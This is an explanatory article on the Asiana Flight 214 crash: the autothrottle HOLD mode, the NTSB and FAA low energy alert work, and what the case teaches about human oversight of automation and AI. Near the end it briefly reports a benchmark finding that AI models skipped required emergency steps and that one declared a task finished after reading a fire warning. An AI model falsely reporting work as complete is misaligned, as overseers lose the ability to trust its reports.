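Reuters' *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash* (2014) reported that investigators wanted Boeing to consider modifying the 777's flight controls. The NTSB's recommendations were milder than an order to redesign the autothrottle. In A-14-42, the NTSB asked the FAA to re-examine the 777's speed control in order to write guidance that would help all manufacturers make their automation more intuitive. In A-14-57, the NTSB asked Boeing to develop and evaluate a modification, using the FAA work on low energy alerts requested in A-14-43. Boeing would therefore have had to wait for that work, which took until 2021.

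It is unclear what the design review led to or whether Boeing has changed the autothrottle logic. The exception to wake-up apparently still existed in 2017, when Sumwalt quizzed the United captain about it.

Boeing warned that any redesign could have unintended consequences. An FAA airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to fix an unsafe condition, concerns the opposite hazard on 777s and followed a case in which the autothrottle failed to disconnect after a pilot pushed the levers forward. That was a malfunction and had no known connection with Flight 214. But a wake-up function that worked from HOLD would also sometimes move levers that a pilot had deliberately set, so Boeing would have to make sure that it did so only when the aircraft was dangerously slow.

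### Low energy alerts

The 777's low-speed alert suited cruising flight, where a pilot who gets a late warning can lower the nose and trade height for speed.

Flight 214 was too low to regain its approach speed by diving. An aircraft's speed is equivalent to a height of v²/2g, where v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. This is about 830 ft at the approach speed of 137 knots and 575 ft at 114 knots, the speed when the alert sounded. Diving back to the approach speed would have taken about 255 ft even without drag, and the aircraft was 124 ft up, so only the engines could restore the speed.

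The NTSB concluded that a low energy alert for use on approach may need to account for airspeed, height and engine response time. It called such an alert "context-dependent".

The FAA gave the job to the Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group, which includes members from industry, regulators, NASA and a pilots' union. Haworth, Feary and Mumaw, in *Response Timing*, a paper for the group, argued that an alert that comes too late is much the same as no alert. They advised designers to add up all the delays before an aircraft recovers:

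- the time the system takes to generate the alert;
- the time the crew takes to recognize it and complete the right actions;
- the time the engines and other equipment take to respond;
- the time the aircraft takes to stop descending and gain speed.

They also recommended using the 95th percentile of measured reaction times to allow for slow crews, because roughly half of all crews would react too late if the average were used.

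Flight 214's alert sounded 11 seconds before impact, at about the last moment when a go-around could have worked. The pilot monitoring took about four seconds to react, so the alert would have had to sound at least 15 seconds before impact to save the aircraft, and earlier to allow for a slower crew.

In its final report, *Low Energy Alerting* (2021), the Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group proposed that new airliners have a "timely low energy alert" in any normal landing configuration. The alert must come early enough for a qualified crew to respond without exceptional skill or alertness. Manufacturers could combine it with automatic protection, such as a system that adds thrust. The alert should work with every combination of autopilot, flight director and autothrottle, so a mode like HOLD could not disable it.

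The group defined low energy as a state in which airspeed, together with height and thrust, is too low or "trending too low". An alert based on this definition could in principle have warned Flight 214's crew as early as 500 ft, when the speed was still on target. But a very sensitive alert would also go off during safe approaches, so the group wanted manufacturers to test for this in ordinary wind, gusts and turbulence.

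Its members agreed unanimously, and the FAA's main advisory committee on rulemaking accepted the report in March 2021. The FAA did not assign the work until January 2018, three and a half years after the NTSB asked for it. The proposed rule would cover only new designs and major changes to existing ones, so it would not require airlines to fit the alert to the 777s they already fly. It is unclear whether the FAA has adopted the rule.

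The same group had already reported on low-speed alerts for new aircraft in 2011 and for existing aircraft in March 2013, four months before the crash. By 2021, neither report had led to new operational requirements.

The group also urged the FAA to look at unstable approaches, since a crew that abandons one early never reaches a low energy state. It acknowledged that pilots are often reluctant to go around, for reasons that technology cannot always fix. But some manufacturers already offer systems that alert the crew when an approach is unstable. On Flight 214, a system that checked thrust and descent rate at 500 ft could have given the pilots 35 seconds' warning.

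## What does the case show about human oversight of automated systems?

On the day the NTSB adopted its report, acting chairman Christopher Hart said that the crew had "over-relied on automated systems they did not fully understand", AOPA reported. He added that automation had made aviation safer but that "the human must be the boss" even in a highly automated aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, he also said that the complexity of aircraft systems had created opportunities for problems their designers never anticipated.

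The pilots of Flight 214 were formally in charge of the aircraft. Either of them could have increased thrust at any moment by pushing the thrust levers forward.

### Who has drawn on the crash

Hart drew two different lessons from the crash. The first was about fading skill: in October 2014 he told a business aviation convention that a pilot with 10,000 hours is not an expert if 9,000 of them were on autopilot, according to Marsh in *Acting NTSB chief says automation affects professionalism*. Later, in *What Can Self-Driving Cars Learn From Aviation?*, Hart described the crash mainly as a design failure. Pilots could be wrong about what the system was doing without knowing it, and he thought such problems often mean that designers paid too little attention to human factors.

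*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, cites Flight 214 among several recent accidents in which pilots who usually fly with automation made errors when something unexpected happened. The auditors found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand.

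In *What Accident Investigation Has Taught Us*, Jana Price of the NTSB (2019) compared Flight 214 with a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, and four older accidents to see which lessons apply to cars. One of the older accidents was a Scandinavian Airlines flight that ran off a runway in 1984 after its autothrottle malfunctioned and the crew did not notice. That investigation led to a recommendation that crews monitor the autothrottle and fly manually as needed, which Flight 214's crew failed to do 29 years later.

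Price concluded that design recommendations apply broadly, while training recommendations work best where users are highly trained and closely regulated. The Tesla driver had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was engaged. The NTSB responded with recommendations on design and data but made none for drivers.

### What an overseer needs

A person who can intervene prevents an accident only by making the right intervention in time. That requires more than access to the controls, and on Flight 214 each of the other requirements was unmet at some point.

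| The overseer must | On Flight 214 |
|---|---|
| know what the machine is doing | All three pilots expected the autothrottle to hold the approach speed |
| watch the right quantity | The pilot monitoring took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed |
| have time to act | The low-speed alert sounded at about the last moment when a go-around could have worked |
| have the skill | The pilot flying was nervous about a visual approach in clear weather |
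| know that the decision is theirs | Each pilot thought the other was responsible for starting a go-around |

Understanding the automation's mode is the requirement a crew can most easily do without, because a pilot who watches the airspeed will see it falling in any mode. Knowing the mode matters mostly because it tells the pilot where to look.

The failures were also connected, because misplaced trust in the autothrottle made the pilots less attentive, which then left them less time to respond. Extra overseers help most when they are likely to make different mistakes, but the third pilot shared the others' belief about the autothrottle, so he added less safety than one might expect.

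### Not knowing that one does not know

Ahrenbach (2017), in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, put the gap between what pilots believe and what they know into formal logic. The central idea is that a pilot's action reveals what the pilot believes. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every action has a safety condition, something that must be true for the action to be safe.
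2. A pilot takes an action only if he believes it is safe, so by acting he reveals that he believes the condition holds.
3. If the condition is in fact false, he cannot know that it holds, because nobody can know something false.
4. A person who believes something also believes that he knows it. The pilot therefore does not know that he lacks this knowledge.

The last step matters most in practice because a pilot who is wrongly sure that the autothrottle is working has no reason to check it, unlike a pilot who is unsure. Ahrenbach proved the general result in Coq, a program that checks proofs, using the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as the main example.

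For Flight 214, Ahrenbach analyzed the moment when the pilot flying lowered the nose after the autothrottle had stopped protecting the speed. This seems the wrong moment, because lowering the nose tends to preserve speed. The speed became dangerous later, when the pilot flying raised the nose with the engines at idle. Ahrenbach's reasoning applies better to that later moment, because raising the nose was safe only if thrust was going to increase.

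Ahrenbach proposed a cockpit monitor based on this logic. It would compare the pilot's inputs with the state of the aircraft, infer which reading the pilot had missed, and dim less important information until the pilot corrected the input. On Flight 214, it might have made the airspeed and the word HOLD stand out on a darkened display. But designers would first have to list the safety conditions for every action, and a designer who had thought of the one relevant to Flight 214 could simply have added an alert for it.

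The assumption that pilots do only what they believe is safe also does not explain part of the accident. The pilot monitoring saw the low speed 11 seconds before he pushed the thrust levers, so he had the crucial information but did not decide quickly enough.

### Three competing lessons

The lesson of Hart's 2014 speech and the 2016 audit is that people need training and continued practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), a paper on people who check the work of AI, cites a test of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent practice predicted how well they flew a precision approach by hand more strongly than total experience did. It also cites simulator research in which pilots who relied on automation kept their control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Planning a descent, where Flight 214's trouble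 began, is a thinking skill.

Practice with visual approaches would have helped earliest, because a pilot used to them would probably have slowed down and descended in good time, and would have had no reason to try FLCH SPD near the runway. But training is an uncertain remedy for inattention. Gan and Gan review research that found that even experts miss problems an automated aid fails to flag, and that training and instructions have not prevented this.

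Removing exceptions from the design would spare pilots from having to remember them. If the autothrottle had returned to SPD when the pilot flying let go of the levers, as he expected it to, it would have begun adding thrust as the speed reached 137 knots, about 35 seconds before impact. The approach would still have been untidy, but the aircraft would have had power when he pulled up.

This remedy works for tired crews and for crews whose instructors never mentioned HOLD. But pilots would lose the convenience of HOLD, and a pilot who switched the autothrottle off to set thrust by hand might forget to switch it back on. Pilots with years of experience with the old logic would also have to unlearn it.

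**Protective automation should act in every mode.** An autothrottle wake-up that worked from HOLD mode would have started adding power about 20 seconds before impact, perhaps in time. That is 15 seconds later than under the simpler logic, but this wake-up would leave HOLD available for normal flying. It would also work when the crew doesn't know the mode, isn't watching the speed and hasn't decided who should act.

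Aerospace America takes the case for automation further. Flight 214 crashed in sunshine while the glideslope was not working. With a working glideslope, according to the magazine, the 777's automatic landing system would probably have landed the plane safely even in thick fog. But the magazine also quotes Clint Balog, a pilot and psychologist at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, who warned that the more automation does, "the less transparent it becomes".

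Pilots also come to rely on automated protections, as the pilot flying had on the Airbus A320. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use other accidents to compare the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing. Airbus sets limits that pilots cannot exceed, while Boeing gives the pilot the final say. They conclude that either approach can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it clearly. That condition is harder to meet when a pilot has moved from one manufacturer's aircraft to the other's, as this one had.

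### Boeing's assumptions about pilots in the 737 MAX

Two later crashes show that automation meant to protect a plane can endanger it. The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings from a single sensor on each plane activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

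According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would readily recognize an unwanted movement of the tail, counter it at once and follow a memorized procedure. Boeing therefore rated the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, but only by moving the tail. It did not simulate the false sensor reading that caused the movement, so its pilots never faced the rattling control column or the warnings that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed, which the false reading also caused. In the real emergencies, the crews faced all of these at once. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it each time until the last few.

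On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, eventually switched off the electric trim, and landed safely. But the NTSB found that the pilots responded differently on each of the three flights, and never as Boeing had assumed. It recommended that the FAA develop tested methods for checking such assumptions. Sumwalt, who had dissented in part from the Flight 214 report, signed the later report as chairman.

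In both cases, safety depended on pilots noticing a problem and responding quickly, even though the 777's autothrottle quietly stayed inactive and MCAS acted forcefully amid many warnings. After Flight 214, Boeing argued that cockpit cues should have prompted a go-around, which also rests on an assumption about how pilots respond.

The comparison is limited because the 2019 recommendations concern how pilots respond when equipment fails or moves the controls without a command, and no equipment failed on Flight 214. A manufacturer could follow the recommendations fully without ever testing what a crew does when the autothrottle is in HOLD.

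### How far the lessons apply to AI

Flight 214 shows that three qualified people can fail to supervise a machine at the same time, but one accident cannot show how often that happens. Price's list of similar accidents cannot show it either, because investigators study crashes and rarely see the occasions when a crew notices the problem in time. Hart points out in his article on cars that people can also be the most adaptable part of a system, as when Captain Sullenberger landed on the Hudson River after birds had damaged both engines.

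Boeing argued that the crew had plenty of cues. This is a good reason to hold the crew partly responsible, but it makes the case more worrying for oversight elsewhere. The pilots had an airspeed indicator, which showed directly whether the autothrottle was maintaining speed. Someone checking an AI system's legal summary or medical advice often has nothing so simple to check it against.

A more serious objection is that the autothrottle differs from a learned AI model. HOLD followed a fixed rule that an instructor could explain in a sentence, but no one can write a complete list of such rules for a learned model. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of AI models on aircraft emergency procedures, found that models sometimes left out a required step in one run of a task and carried it out in another. One model read an electrical fire warning and submitted the task as finished on its next turn.

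Of the three lessons, independent checks on the result, such as an airspeed alert that works in every mode, therefore look the most promising for AI. Training people on known exceptions will do less, since many exceptions are unknown, and developers cannot remove exceptions they haven't found. Predictable behavior doesn't guarantee safety either. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) points out that a tool with repeatable outputs still needs validation, and HOLD, which behaved the same way every time, is a good example.

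People who oversee AI systems may have more time to act than Flight 214's pilots, who had seconds. Someone reviewing computer code or a loan decision can often take minutes or hours. Drivers of partly automated cars are in a situation closer to the pilots', with far less training. In March 2026 the NTSB found that overreliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes of Fords using BlueCruise, a hands-free driving system. It asked for better monitoring of drivers and changes to the system, much as it had after the Williston crash.

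Some of the newest research on overseeing AI shares sources with the Flight 214 debate. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures between people and AI agents, cites a 1995 *Human Factors* paper on mode error. Gan and Gan's work is more closely linked to the debate, because it relies on the 2016 audit that named the flight and on the 2013 report by the FAA and industry working group.

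Gan and Gan argue that a better automated checker can leave people less able to cope without it, because an organization has less reason to pay for practice. In a worked example from their model, a more informative checker raises the share of errors caught from 86.8% to 99.3% while it is running. When the checker first fails, staff who used the better one catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% for staff who used the weaker one. The nearest measurement is from medicine, where doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after clinics introduced AI to help find growths. That study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the drop.

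The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns several of the conditions for oversight into law. Article 14, reproduced in DATUREX's *Human oversight*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The article also covers awareness of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires organizations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But as Gan and Gan note, the Act does not specify how those people are to stay competent once AI does the routine work. Flight 214's pilots would formally have met much of this standard, since they were properly qualified and had full authority over the aircraft.
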